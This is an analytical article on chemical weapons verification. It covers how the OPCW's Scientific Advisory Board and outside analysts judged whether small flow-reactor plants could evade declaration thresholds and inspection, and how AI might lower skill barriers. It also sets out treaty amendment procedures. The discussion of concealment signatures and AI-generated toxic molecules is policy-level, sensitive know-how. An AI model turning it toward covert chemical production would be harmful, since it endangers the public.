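The danger a small plant poses also depends on how much of a chemical a violator would need. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes a "significant quantity" for each main type of nuclear material, which it uses to help plan inspections. The OPCW does not appear to have an official equivalent for chemical weapons. The Convention bans them in any amount, so their illegality does not depend on such a figure.

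The phrase "militarily significant" was prominent in the US Senate's debate about joining the Convention. One contribution in the Congressional Record (1996) used it to set a verification standard under which the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation and respond before its security suffered. Verification could meet this standard and still miss some smaller violations.

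In 1997 the US Senate considered a condition that would have kept the United States out of the Convention until the president could certify high confidence in detecting illicit production or storage of one metric ton of chemical agent within a year. Supporters of the treaty called the standard unachievable and disputed that a ton was the right figure (Congressional Record, 1997). General John Shalikashvili, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had testified that the amount that mattered was "totally scenario dependent" and depended on the military objective, the number of troops and the target's defences, among other things. He also pointed out that an army needs weapons to put the agent in, ways to handle it and trained troops, each of which other countries might detect.

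The estimates in the same speech range from one ton to a thousand. Studies for the US Defense Department had found that it would take several hundred to a thousand tons to seriously disrupt American logistics in a war. Iran and Iraq had used tens of tons a month against each other without changing the course of their war. But Shalikashvili thought a single ton might have a real political impact, especially in a terrorist attack on unprotected people.

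The one-ton condition, proposed as number 33, was dropped. The treaty's supporters had asked the Senate to strike out five conditions. The Senate then approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 with 28 conditions, according to a presidential statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

The Convention's one-tonne limits for Schedule 1 chemicals do not imply that smaller amounts are harmless. The 0.9 tonnes a year in the example above is very little for an army at war, but the relevant quantity for an attack on civilians could be much smaller. A warning that a small plant could make a "militarily significant" amount therefore means little unless it is clear which use is meant.

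## What has the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board warned of?

The Scientific Advisory Board has raised two concerns about small plants. Since 2003 it has followed small flow reactors, mainly because they could make a plant for toxic chemicals harder to recognise and safer to run. Since 2015 it has also pointed out that some companies make very potent drugs and toxins in amounts too small to declare. In its discussions of flow reactors, the Board does not argue that microreactors could make weapons while staying below the declaration thresholds, though later summaries often merge the two concerns into that warning.

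Both concerns are judgements about what could happen, and neither is based on a known case of misuse. The Board relies on published research, its members' expertise, workshops and briefings, and does not have intelligence reports. For its 2018 report it could draw on 453 presentations by 201 speakers, according to the OPCW. In its first report for a Review Conference, which the OPCW published in April 2003, the Board noted that it had no access to intelligence about new chemical agents. It saw confidential information only if member states had submitted it to the OPCW.

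### 2003: flexible plants and fading signatures

Microreactors first appeared in the 2003 report, which listed them alongside process automation, new catalysts and biotechnology as technologies that were making chemical plants more versatile. But the Board was thinking mainly of multipurpose batch plants, which were already common and could readily switch between products.

Some of these plants had safety and containment features like those of past weapons factories. The Board concluded that a small but growing number of small and medium-sized plants were highly relevant to the Convention, even though they were classed as "other chemical production facilities". It expected that a small percentage of the industry's flexible plants could make chemical weapons agents directly or after an easy conversion.

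Plants in that class make enough unlisted chemicals for their governments to declare them, so the Board was worried about plants that the OPCW already had on its list but had seldom visited. It wrote that inspectors still knew little about them, and it recommended more inspections, provided that these did not come at the expense of inspections at plants handling scheduled chemicals. It also wanted the OPCW to choose the riskiest sites instead of just visiting more of them. It advised inspectors to spend less time auditing figures and more time walking through the plant and talking to its staff about what it could do.

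This advice reflected doubts about output as a measure of risk. The Board thought that a plant's capability "may be an even bigger concern" than what it actually made. Even so, it did not ask for lower thresholds. It accepted that some risk would remain whichever chemicals were monitored, because verification also had to be acceptable, feasible and affordable.

The 2003 report also introduced the idea of production signatures, which later became central to the debate about microreactors. A signature is an observable trace of production, such as a building, a purchase, waste or an emission. The Board wrote that new processes and equipment, including microreactors, had made some plants look very different from traditional ones, and that certain "traditional signatures" of hazardous production were disappearing. It concluded that inspectors needed training to recognise the new equipment. The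 Director-General passed the requests for training and for more inspections on to the member states.

In 2003, the Board discussed the fading signatures as a problem for inspectors already inside a plant. It did not yet discuss whether microreactors could help someone hide a plant.

### 2008 and 2012: how much would a microreactor hide?

The Board's next report, which the OPCW published in February 2008, dealt with microreactors more directly. The Board wrote that microreactors adapted to make highly toxic compounds would not show the traditional signatures, and that microreactors could also greatly shorten the step from research to production for a new toxic compound.

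But the Board also observed that few companies used microreactors. They had become more common in research laboratories, including industrial ones, but factories were adopting them more slowly than some people had predicted. The Board therefore asked only for a "watching brief", meaning that somebody should follow the technology and report any change. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that turning a new toxic compound into a chemical weapon would take a major offensive programme. Moving more quickly from laboratory to production would shorten only one part of that work.

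The 2008 passage discusses the reactor almost in isolation from the rest of the plant. It also states that microreactors eliminate the problems of scaling up, which is too strong because numbering up has its own problems.

The Board was more careful four years later, in the report that the OPCW published in October 2012. It wrote that numbering up avoids considerable effort and "some of the problems" of scaling up, and repeated that microreactor systems, by themselves, would not show the physical signatures of larger industrial plants. But it added, as the 2008 report had not, that production on a moderate or large scale would most likely require equipment to handle raw materials, process the output and store the product, as in a traditional factory. This equipment, along with the signature left by the precursors, would make an illicit plant harder to hide.

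Quoting only the sentence about missing signatures therefore gives half of the Board's view. The other half fits the experience of drug companies such as Lilly, whose flow plants needed much more than reactors. Some precursors are also scheduled chemicals, so their producers may already appear in declarations and national totals.

The Board applied this reassurance only to moderate and large-scale production. It did not say what amounts it meant or discuss how visible a smaller operation would be, so its argument is more convincing for an army's stockpile than for an attack on civilians.

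The 2012 report also gave the Board's fullest account of what microreactors could not do:

- Most were custom-built for one chemical process, although modular versions existed, so a buyer could not treat them as general-purpose equipment.
- They handled solids poorly, which ruled out some processing steps.
- Developing a workable process would still take time, experienced technical staff and considerable investment in research, even if the move from research to production became much faster.

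The Board concluded that the technology "clearly requires monitoring". It advised the OPCW's Technical Secretariat to build up expertise in microreactors, biological production and green chemistry, which aims to use fewer hazardous substances and create less waste. It wrote that all three might affect inspections of industry. This advice goes beyond monitoring because it asks the Secretariat to acquire skills, but it is still a request to prepare for a possible problem.

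The 2012 passage is the most useful of the Board's statements on microreactors because it covers a whole plant instead of a single component and gives reasons on both sides that readers can check against industry experience.

### 2015: potent products in small amounts

The concern about thresholds came from a temporary working group of the Board, which the Director-General convened in March 2013 to study verification. The group met six times and published its findings in June 2015 as the OPCW report *Verification*.

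The group came to the subject of thresholds while discussing which processes count as synthesis. Under the rules for unlisted organic chemicals, only what a plant has "produced by synthesis" counts, and member states disagreed about whether this included biological processes, such as fermentation. The Board had long held that it should include any process designed to form a chemical. While examining what this would mean for declarations, the group added, as a further consideration, that more plants were making organic chemicals in low volumes.

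The group wrote that such a plant might or might not matter to the Convention, but that some of the products could be highly relevant. Its examples were highly active pharmaceutical ingredients, including powerful opioids used in anaesthesia, and toxins used in cancer therapy. A plant making them might produce less than the declaration threshold, in which case the OPCW's inspection system would not cover it.

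The gap the group describes comes from the potency of the products, and would exist whether companies used flow reactors or stirred vessels. The group does not mention microreactors or flow chemistry in this passage.

Recommendation 10 of the report was that the Board and the "industry cluster", in which member states discuss the rules for industry, should address the thresholds for plants that make highly relevant chemicals and consider revising the product group codes. States use these codes to describe what a declared site makes, and the OPCW gives some of them more weight when it selects sites for inspection.

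The recommendation included no new figure and no test for deciding which chemicals are "highly relevant", and the report gave no estimate of how many plants were involved. The group's summary says only that the matter "requires further consideration".

By the end of April 2015, 80 states had declared 4,417 other chemical production facilities since the treaty took effect, and the OPCW had inspected about 1,400 of them. The group recommended exempting some of the least relevant, such as soap makers, from declaration. If an exempt plant later began to make a chemical that was not exempt, its government would have to declare the plant.

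Both recommendations were meant to make better use of limited inspection resources. The group suggested taking some large, harmless plants off the list and looking at whether some small, potent ones should go on it. It also considered asking states to declare the type of process and plant at each site, which would have given the OPCW more information about capability, but it doubted that broad changes to declarations were possible in the short term.

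Timperley, the Board's chair, presented the proposals to member states that October in a briefing to the industry cluster, *Recommendations on verification from the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB)* (2015). The briefing listed the review of thresholds as one of several actions for governments, and Timperley stressed that no recommendation should burden the chemical industry unnecessarily. According to an OPCW note, the Director-General said that he agreed with the working group's report.

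### 2018: both concerns in one report

The Board's 2018 report to the OPCW contains both concerns, but gives them very different treatment.

Among its main recommendations, the Board wrote that "many facilities worldwide" made toxic chemicals that might be relevant to the Convention in quantities below the declaration thresholds. It added toxins for cosmetic use to the earlier examples. Companies make botulinum toxin for anti-wrinkle treatments, for instance. The Board said that it should address the thresholds for such plants itself, and that its recommendations should be considered.

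This was stronger language than in 2015, when the working group had written of "an increasing number" of low-volume plants. But the Board still gave no count, so the stronger wording does not show that anyone had measured the gap since then. An annex to the report repeats the 2015 recommendation almost word for word, including the request, by then three years old, that the Board and the industry cluster study the thresholds.

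The Board also noted that more plants were using microbes or enzymes to make chemicals, and thought that someone would need to assess how relevant these plants were to the Convention. There might be grounds to exempt certain types of plant, or a need to review the thresholds for declaration and inspection.

The Board acknowledged that chemists could synthesise some toxins and similar substances, but thought it impractical to misuse these methods to make large quantities for weapons. Inspectors may therefore want to know about a plant that makes potent substances even if it poses little immediate danger.

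Flow reactors, by contrast, do not appear in the report's recommendations on chemical production. The Board discussed them in an annex, mostly favourably. It noted that researchers were increasingly using them to discover new chemicals, and that the range of reactions they could run reliably was growing. By linking several reactors, chemists could make more than one medicine with a single system. The Board also suggested that flow reactors could help OPCW laboratories, for example by producing small reference samples for chemical analysis.

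The Board pointed out that anyone who wanted to use the technology secretly to make toxic chemicals would also have to deal with leaks and blockages. It wrote that the use of microreactors to reduce the footprint of a system making chemical warfare agents "remains of concern". It added that ordinary laboratory glassware also has a small footprint when used to make small amounts.

The remark about glassware weakens the warning considerably, because a microreactor does little to make a small operation more compact if standard bench equipment is already small. The 2012 report dealt with large-scale production, where feed tanks, processing equipment and storage would make a plant conspicuous whatever reactor it used. The two reports imply that a microreactor's small footprint would matter most for intermediate amounts, too large for bench glassware but small enough for the rest of the plant to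 stay compact. The Board has never said how wide that range is, or whether it includes any amount that matters for weapons.

The Board also did not expect flow production to spread quickly through the drug industry. Companies compete to bring medicines to market sooner, so they have reason to avoid any technology that adds development time. They would also have to satisfy regulators again if they changed how they made an existing product. The Board therefore expected new production methods to arrive mainly with new drugs.

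### 2023: a stronger claim with less behind it

By 2023 the Board had become much more optimistic about the technology. In its report for that year's Review Conference, published in February, it wrote that continuous flow manufacturing was gaining momentum and called flow chemistry one of the most promising emerging technologies in the chemical and pharmaceutical industries. It said that solids and the limited versatility of the modules still caused problems, but that advances in other fields were rapidly solving them. AI was helping chemists find reaction pathways suited to flow reactors, which can differ from those used in batch vessels.

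The Board saw a direct benefit for disarmament. Flow systems are modular, mobile and safer than many alternatives, so a team could bring one to a site and destroy chemical agents there. The last declared stockpiles were almost gone by then, and the Board expected the OPCW to turn to old, abandoned and sea-dumped weapons. Mobile equipment might suit some of these, since old munitions are sometimes found far from any destruction plant. The Board did not discuss how much agent such a system could destroy or what it would cost.

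The Board also warned that non-State actors, such as terrorist groups, could exploit the greater safety and often higher yields of flow reactors to carry out hazardous reactions. It wrote that this could lead to "the large-scale production of toxic or energetic materials". Energetic materials include explosives and propellants.

The safety argument is reasonable, because a feature that protects workers in a drug factory would also protect someone making a poison, and the risk of injury is one of the things that hinders amateurs. But large-scale production needs much more than a safe reactor. In 2012 the Board listed experienced staff, development time, research money and supporting equipment among the requirements, and in 2018 it discussed secret production mainly in terms of small amounts. In the 2023 passage, the Board did not explain how a non-State group would overcome these obstacles,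 or what it meant by "large-scale".

Outsiders also cannot easily check the claim, because the Board removed all references to scientific literature and other open sources from the published report and offered a fully referenced version only to member states on request. The sentence about large-scale production is the Board's most alarming statement on flow reactors, but it deserves less weight than the more detailed account from 2012.

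One of the obstacles from 2012 had become smaller. In a separate discussion of 3D printing, the Board wrote that before 2016 only experts could make flow reactors to the necessary standard, but that people could now print small ones easily and affordably. This makes the reactor more accessible, though it doesn't provide a tested process or the equipment around it.

The recommendations suggest that the Board did not regard either concern as a priority. None of the 45 paragraphs mentions flow chemistry or declaration thresholds. The closest advice is to watch whether AI and robots could automate the design and production of toxic chemicals, and to stay informed about 3D printing. The request to study thresholds, which appeared in 2015 and 2018, is missing, and the Board did not say whether it had completed the study, abandoned it or left it to the member states.

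### From reactors to artificial intelligence

The Board's attention has since moved further towards AI. The programme for its May 2024 meeting included a briefing on the move from batch to flow in organic chemistry, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024), but none of the resulting recommendations concerned flow reactors or thresholds. The most prominent was to set up a temporary working group on AI and related technologies. Because AI was developing so quickly and could affect so much of the OPCW's work, the Board wanted the group to focus on specific questions, ideally defined at a workshop beforehand. The group reported in March 2026.

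Flow chemistry is part of this newer subject because automated laboratories often combine planning software with flow equipment. The earlier reports examined what trained chemists could do with a small reactor, while the work on AI also examines how far software could replace some of their knowledge.

During a discussion of chemical terrorism at the 2024 meeting, the Board's chair suggested "red-teaming" emerging technologies, an exercise in which experts act as an adversary to find out what a technology can and cannot do. The secretary of the OPCW's working group on terrorism agreed that this could be valuable but said there were no immediate plans for it. A well-controlled exercise could help settle questions that the Board has so far answered by reasoning alone, such as whether a non-State group could benefit from flow reactors.

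Board members also asked whether the OPCW's education advisers could help small and medium-sized chemical companies understand the Convention's rules. The advisers' secretary replied that this was outside their mandate and would need support from the Director-General or the Technical Secretariat. Such help would matter if the thresholds were lowered, because the change would affect many companies that have never had to think about declarations.

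### How the two concerns became one

People understandably merge the two concerns. The Board's 2018 report discusses the slow adoption of continuous flow in one paragraph and undeclared plants for potent drugs in the next. A single plant can also raise both concerns, as Lilly's prexasertib line does.

But either concern can arise without the other. A company that makes a potent cancer drug in batch vessels instead of a flow reactor may fall below the declaration threshold. A flow plant that makes 300 tonnes of a harmless organic chemical a year is well above it, unless a treaty exemption applies.

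The evidence for the gap in the thresholds is stronger than the evidence for the concern about microreactors. The gap follows from the treaty's figures and the known output of companies that make potent drugs, though it is uncertain how many plants fall into it and how much they matter. The concern about microreactors depends on more assumptions. It assumes that someone wants to make a chemical weapon, can develop a process that works in flow, can supply and run the rest of the plant, and would be easier to catch if they used ordinary equipment. The Board itself has questioned several of these assumptions.

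Treating the concerns as one can also lead to the wrong remedy, because a lower threshold would cover honest makers of potent drugs but would not help find a hidden microreactor. In 2003 the Board advised training inspectors to recognise new equipment, but this helps only at the plants they visit.

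## Do outside analysts' warnings hold up against the evidence?

Analysts outside the OPCW have often given stronger warnings than its Scientific Advisory Board. Together they make three claims about small flow plants: that they can make significant amounts of toxic chemicals while staying below the Convention's thresholds, that they would escape detection altogether, and that they put chemical weapons within reach of new actors. Few analysts make all three, and some are thinking mainly of states, others of terrorists or assassins. This difference matters because a plant far too small to supply an army may still be much larger than an assassin needs.

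### Who worries about whom

One of the earliest warnings, *Trends in processing and manufacturing that will affect implementation* (*Pure and Applied Chemistry*, 2002), mentioned military and terrorist uses but focused mainly on the work of OPCW inspectors. According to this review, computer-controlled microreactors could make "significant quantities" of toxic chemicals, including scheduled ones, while taking up very little room inside a larger factory. The review also warned that new catalysts and automated controls would reduce the emissions that might reveal what a plant was making. It expressed less concern about automated methods of finding new poisons, describing them as unlikely to seriously affect the OPCW's work in the near future.

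Tuan Nguyen, a fellow at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was more worried about hidden plants. The laboratory summarised his paper for *Science* in a press release, *Technological advances could reduce effectiveness of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2005). Nguyen argued that the equipment would suit clandestine operations because it needs little space and leaves few detectable traces. He pointed out that chemists had already made several lethal chemicals in microreactors, though nobody yet knew everything the reactors could make. He wanted the OPCW to work with the technology's inventors and industry to identify immediate threats. He also wanted governments to carry out UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which calls on them to make proliferation a crime and to control exports. These remedies suggest that he had smugglers and terrorists in mind as well as states.

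The US weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker was most concerned about governments. In *The Future of Chemical Weapons* (2010), he described a "breakout" scenario, which he credited to the defence analyst Michael Moodie. In this scenario, a member state would secretly develop and test a production process, spread the ability to use it across its civilian industry, and make weapons only when a war or crisis came. Other countries would then have little time to improve their defences. Tucker cited an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of declared plants making unlisted chemicals had flexible equipment that a government could divert fairly easily.

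In 2008 the OPCW inspected 118 of the 4,478 eligible sites in that class, or 2.6 per cent. All 4,478 were already above the inspection threshold, so Tucker's main concern was the small number of inspections. He wanted many more, better aimed at multipurpose plants, and more detailed voluntary declarations. Coverage has hardly improved since. If about as many sites were eligible in 2024, the 137 inspections that year covered roughly 3 per cent of them.

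In a 2012 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Daoudi and colleagues wrote that microreactors could safely make significant quantities of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals, and possibly Schedule 3 chemicals. They added that inspectors might find such production harder to recognise than older methods. They favoured sorting plants into risk categories and ranking multipurpose plants as higher risk.

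The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published a very different warning. Dan Kaszeta's *Small-Scale Chemical and Biological Production* deals with terrorist attacks and assassinations instead of war. Kaszeta concluded that small-scale production can be easy to conceal because it needs only modest money, premises, labour and materials. He thought that automation and microfluidics, the handling of liquids in tiny channels, had made covert production easier. He did not expect any single policy to solve the problem. His six recommendations include more support for police and security services, better technical intelligence, and safeguards for equipment that laboratories and factories no longer need.

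These publications agree on a good deal, but they are not independent evidence. The 2002 review and the SIPRI study both use the phrase "significant quantities" without giving a figure. Tucker draws on expert work organised by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, as do Daoudi and colleagues, and the Union also publishes the journal that carried the 2002 review. The SIPRI study's passage on microreactors cites only a 1997 trade magazine article. Much of the agreement may therefore come from a small circle of experts reading the same material.

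### Can a small plant make enough to matter?

A small plant can make potent chemicals in amounts below the thresholds, as drug companies legally do. A line like Lilly's makes 0.9 tonnes a year, and whether that amount is significant depends on who wants it.

One production line with Lilly's output would make very little for an army preparing for a major war. Tucker reports South Korean government estimates that North Korea holds between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The line would need almost 2,800 years to produce the lower amount. To make that much in ten years, a state would need about 280 such lines, which together would produce 250 tonnes a year, more than the highest threshold in the Convention.

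Tucker also writes that hundreds or thousands of miniature reactors working in parallel could make tons of chemicals an hour, and that the technology could in effect shrink a chemical plant to the size of a bedroom. Both claims may be true, but they are unlikely to be true of the same plant, and a reader who combines them will overestimate the threat. A plant that makes a tonne an hour must take in at least a tonne of material an hour and store or ship its output. It would also pass the 200-tonne threshold in less than nine days.

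Some states have wanted much less chemical agent than North Korea. When Libya joined the Convention in 2004, it gave up a little over 24 tonnes of mustard gas. That was its whole stockpile, and it weighed less than the 30 tonnes a year at which a government must declare a plant making a Schedule 3 chemical. Libya had hidden its production plant inside a pharmaceutical factory, which supports the concern that a state can run a small weapons programme behind a civilian front. But it did so without the small flow reactors that drug companies have since adopted.

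The Convention bans making any amount of mustard gas for weapons, so the thresholds would not have excused Libya's plant if the Convention had applied to it. The phrase "below the thresholds" is therefore misleading when analysts apply it to a secret weapons plant, because no government would declare such a plant, whatever its size.

Assassinations show that the yearly amount may matter little. In 2017 Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of the North Korean leader, died after two women attacked him with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport. North Korea denied involvement. In 2018 someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. RUSI (2021) quoted news coverage of Kaszeta's paper that gave this attack as an example of the danger. In 2020 there was a similar attempt on the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Western governments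 have blamed Russia for the attacks on Skripal and Navalny.

A threshold of a few grams would not have helped in any of these cases either. After the Skripal attack, the Convention's members instead added four groups of nerve agents to Schedule 1. Honest producers must now declare those chemicals above very small amounts, and the OPCW has a clearer basis for checking that declared plants are not making them.

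The claim about quantity therefore holds for assassination, terrorism and some small state programmes, but not for a single compact line supplying a large army.

### What would still give a plant away?

None of these analysts shows that a small flow plant would escape detection altogether, and most claim less. The 2002 review and the SIPRI study say inspectors' work would be harder. Nguyen says little signature would remain. Tucker uses the strongest wording, writing that miniature equipment produces so little surplus heat and waste that it "could eliminate the traditional intelligence 'signatures'" of illicit production.

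Heat and waste are "traditional" signs that people outside a plant may be able to observe, and a smaller, cleaner plant would make them fainter. Other signs do not depend on the reactor. The Scientific Advisory Board noted in 2012 that production on a moderate or large scale would still need equipment for handling raw materials and products. In *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific* (2022), Forman and Kelle, who both used to work for the OPCW, list chemical engineering, waste disposal, protective equipment, decontamination, medical treatments and delivery systems among the requirements of an advanced programme. Each of these requires people, purchases and buildings, any of which might attract attention.

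Nguyen also expected one of these other signs, purchases of precursors, to reveal less, because a violator could use microreactors to make precursors instead of buying them. That concern is reasonable, but the plant would then need more equipment and more trained people, and it would still have to obtain simpler ingredients. Each of these needs would create another risk of discovery.

On the other hand, a sign is useful only if somebody notices it. Meyle and Wilson (2025), researchers at the University of Illinois, report in *Emerging Technologies in Chemical Threat Reduction* that more than half of the yearly national declarations on imports and exports of dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and military uses, contain inconsistencies. Many of these are honest mistakes, but they make suspicious transactions harder to spot. Meyle and Wilson are concerned about both states and non-state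 groups, and propose using AI to compare trade records and flag anomalies.

Tucker's own example of a breakout strategy suggests that intelligence agencies have other ways to learn about a programme. In 2008 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran maintained dual-use facilities intended to make chemical agents in times of need. Tucker took this to mean that Iran might no longer have a stockpile. Outsiders cannot check the US assessment, but if it was correct, the agencies had learned of an intention to produce weapons at plants that were not known to be making them, and they are unlikely to have learned this from heat and waste alone.

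Detection is harder when the amounts are very small. In the Skripal and Kim cases, the public learned of the poison only after somebody had used it, and nobody has suggested that British or Malaysian authorities had found the place of production beforehand. This fits Kaszeta's judgement that small efforts can be easy to conceal. But a few grams of poison would be hard to find whether the maker used a flow reactor or standard laboratory equipment, so these cases provide little evidence about whether flow reactors make concealment easier.

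Detecting a violation may also not lead to action. The United States had publicly accused other members of violations by 2010, yet challenge inspections were still unused in 2025. Among the reasons Tucker gives are that the accused state may retaliate with a request of its own, and that a guilty state may appear innocent if inspectors find no clear proof. Better sensors or intelligence would not remove this political obstacle. Tucker suggested that governents use challenge inspections for lesser questions, such as whether a plant should have been declared, so that a request would seem less like an accusation.

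The narrower claim in the 2002 review and the SIPRI study holds up. An inspector trained on older plants might well fail to recognise a compact production line in a corner of a large factory. This is a smaller problem than an undetectable weapons plant would be, and training can reduce it.

### Aum Shinrikyo had money and still failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the best-known case of a non-State group making chemical weapons. It attacked the city of Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995. Forman and Kelle put the toll at 19 deaths, with more than 1,000 people needing hospital treatment.

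The cult had much larger ambitions. It tried biological weapons first and turned to chemicals when it could not overcome the difficulties. It put considerable resources into making chemicals but failed to produce them on a large scale. Forman and Kelle conclude that chemical weapons do not automatically give terrorists an easy path to mass casualties, though they add that the Tokyo attack caused mass disruption.

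Part of the cult's difficulty was organisational. Factory staff need months or years of stability to work on problems, and a criminal group cannot count on that. Police suspected the cult after the Matsumoto attack, and its members knew about the investigation. The cult stopped production in early 1995. When a police raid seemed imminent, it rushed into the Tokyo attack and used a crude method of dispersal.

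A modern flow reactor might have made parts of the cult's work safer or more compact, but it would not have kept the police away or given the cult a reliable way to deliver what it made. The cult would also still have had to develop a process, which takes even experienced drug companies a long time.

The cult failed to produce at scale, but the smaller amounts it made killed people in two cities. The case therefore counts against the idea that terrorists can easily acquire an arsenal, but supports the concern that small quantities matter. It does not test the OPCW's inspections, because the Convention took effect only in 1997.

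Aum Shinrikyo is unusual in having made a nerve agent. Forman and Kelle cite a study that found 321 chemical attacks between 1970 and 2015 in the Global Terrorism Database. They observe that recent attacks, by states as well as other groups, have relied on old or simple means, including chlorine, which chemists have known for more than 200 years. Tucker describes Tamil Tiger rebels in Sri Lanka seizing chlorine from a paper mill in 1990, and insurgents in Iraq using it in 2007 before giving up after some months. Neither group had to set up a chemical plant, and better production technology does little for attackers who can steal or buy something toxic.

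Forman and Kelle accordingly put more weight on national laws, security at chemical sites and governments' willingness to use the Convention's tools. In *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026), the US specialists Arnold and Mauroni argue more generally that speculation about new technology distracts policymakers from weapons that states already use, such as the chloropicrin that Russia has used in Ukraine. They want officials to test each scenario's assumptions against real incidents before basing policy on it. They mainly criticise predictions about AI and biological weapons, but the same test is useful here. No real incident has so far supported the idea that flow reactors will turn terrorists into producers of chemical weapons.

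Still, records of past attacks are a poor guide to a technology that attackers have had little chance to use. The records are also getting worse. According to Arnold and Mauroni, in 2024 the US government stopped funding a University of Maryland database of such incidents, and its team still collects data but can no longer maintain it.

The claim about new actors is more plausible for states. A government can provide money, trained staff and years of protected development time, and multipurpose plants are spreading to countries that once had little chemical industry. Tucker also notes that the industry's worldwide growth has given many people the relevant expertise. Yet he estimates that, as the technology spread, the number of countries with chemical weapons fell from nearly twenty in the 1980s to about half a dozen by 2010. The ability to make these weapons evidently does not lead many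 governments to want them. However, the count would miss a state that had kept only a hidden ability to start production, which is what Tucker feared.

### No public case involves a flow reactor

More than twenty years after the 2002 review, no public case appears to link a flow reactor to a chemical weapons programme. Neither Aum Shinrikyo nor the better-known assassinations provide an example.

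The lack of any known use of flow reactors to make chemical weapons is some evidence against the most urgent warnings. If the reactors had quickly become the obvious choice, they might have turned up in a prosecution, a defector's account or the inspection of a dismantled programme. States and terrorists have also caused serious harm without any known use of them, which suggests that they are not necessary.

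But it is fairly weak evidence. Only eight states have declared chemical weapons to the OPCW, and most of what they declared dates from before small flow plants were common. Few programmes have come to light since then, so investigators have had few chances to find a flow reactor in one. Governments that investigate an assassination may never find the laboratory, or may keep what they know secret, and a plant that stayed covert would not appear in the public record.

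The lack of a case also has no bearing on the gap in declarations, which concerns companies that obey the law.

### Does AI replace the missing chemist?

One of the main arguments for doubting that flow reactors will help non-State groups is that these groups lack the necessary skill. Forman and Kelle write that any technology requires expertise, resources and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. AI could weaken this argument by giving people advice that once required a specialist, while automated laboratories could do some of the practical work.

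Much of the concern began with a demonstration that Meyle and Wilson describe. In 2022, at a Swiss conference on technology and disarmament, the developers of a drug-discovery program showed that when they set it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it generated more than 40,000 in less than six hours, including some known chemical weapons.

The program listed molecules that it predicted would be toxic, but nobody had to make them, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work. Meyle and Wilson acknowledge that making such molecules in the quantities and forms needed for weapons "may not be trivial". Tucker made a similar point in 2010 about poisons that drug companies discover by accident. A military agent must also meet practical requirements such as stability in storage, which most toxic molecules may not meet.

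Other software helps chemists plan how to make a molecule. Meyle and Wilson point out that its developers usually train it on reactions from research laboratories, which may not work well on a larger scale. That limits its value to someone who wants to produce an illicit drug or a chemical weapon, but it is not a permanent safeguard. One research group had already trained a planning program on thousands of industrial reactions to study illicit drug production, and researchers have strong commercial reasons to make the software better at scaling up.

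In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the OPCW's working group on AI warned that people could misuse AI tools to reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. The group was particularly interested in the combination of AI with automated laboratories. Such laboratories are still most common in advanced research settings, the group wrote, but commercial systems, modular equipment and remote operation are making them easier to use. If they reduce the need for human know-how, the traditional indicators of weapons work may change.

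The group recommended that the OPCW follow the field formally, work with leading developers, assess the technology regularly and run exercises based on realistic uses. It also recommended that the OPCW develop indicators of AI misuse and share them with member states. Under these proposals, the OPCW would measure any loss of the skill barrier, which the group did not say had already happened.

AI is most likely to help with knowledge that people can put into words, such as how to interpret a result or what might have gone wrong. Automated equipment can replace some manual skill, but someone still has to obtain, install and maintain it. Neither provides premises, a steady supply of materials or loyal staff, and a group must still avoid police attention. Aum Shinrikyo's history suggests that these problems can defeat even a well-funded group.

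AI could nevertheless ease the organisational problems of staffing and secrecy, because a group that needs fewer specialists has fewer people to recruit and fewer who might inform on it. Remote laboratories may have the opposite effect, because the companies that run them can screen customers and keep records of their requests. How much protection this gives will depend on whether the companies do so.

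Little public evidence shows how large these effects are in chemistry. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a 2026 newsletter commentary by osint4cbrne, argues that AI developers test for biological risks in much more detail than for chemical ones. OpenAI, for example, combines the two in one category and uses biological tests as its indicator. The commentary adds that existing chemical tests mostly measure what a model knows or refuses to answer. It is a weak source for a claim about the whole field, but the distinction is sound, because a model's score on chemistry questions does not show whether it could help a real group run a plant.

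AI probably helps most when people already have part of what they need, such as a government with a small chemical industry or a well-funded group with a few trained chemists. Good advice could save them months of failed experiments. A person with no laboratory, materials or experience would gain much less, though cheaper automated equipment could narrow that difference.

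## Could the thresholds be lowered or replaced?

Member states can lower the thresholds, but none of the tonnage figures appears to have changed since governments began signing the Convention in 1993. In 2015 a working group of the Scientific Advisory Board asked for a review of the thresholds for makers of highly relevant chemicals, and eleven years later states are still discussing it. The treaty's amendment rules explain part of the delay, but money and the lack of an obvious replacement for tonnage are probably larger obstacles.

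### Two ways to change the treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* contains an ordinary procedure for amendments and a simplified one for technical changes to the annexes. Only a member state can start either of them. The ordinary procedure has four steps:

1. A state sends its text to the Director-General, who circulates it.
2. At least a third of the members (65 of the present 193) must say within 30 days that they support considering it.
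3. An Amendment Conference votes. A majority of all members must vote in favour, and a single vote against defeats the amendment.
4. Every state that voted in favour must ratify or accept the amendment. It takes effect for all members 30 days after the last of them does so.

The simplified procedure has no ratification step and no veto:

1. A state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to assess the consequences.
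2. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection.
3. Members have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
4. If a state objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session. It tries for consensus but can settle the matter by a two-thirds majority.
5. An approved change normally takes effect for everyone 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

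A change that nobody opposes could therefore be in force within about 14 months.

The tonnage thresholds are in the Verification Annex. States can change them by the simplified procedure only if the change is purely administrative or technical. A reluctant government could argue that lowering a threshold is a question of policy, even though it looks technical, because it would put new legal duties on companies. If the Council could not settle the dispute, the Conference would decide.

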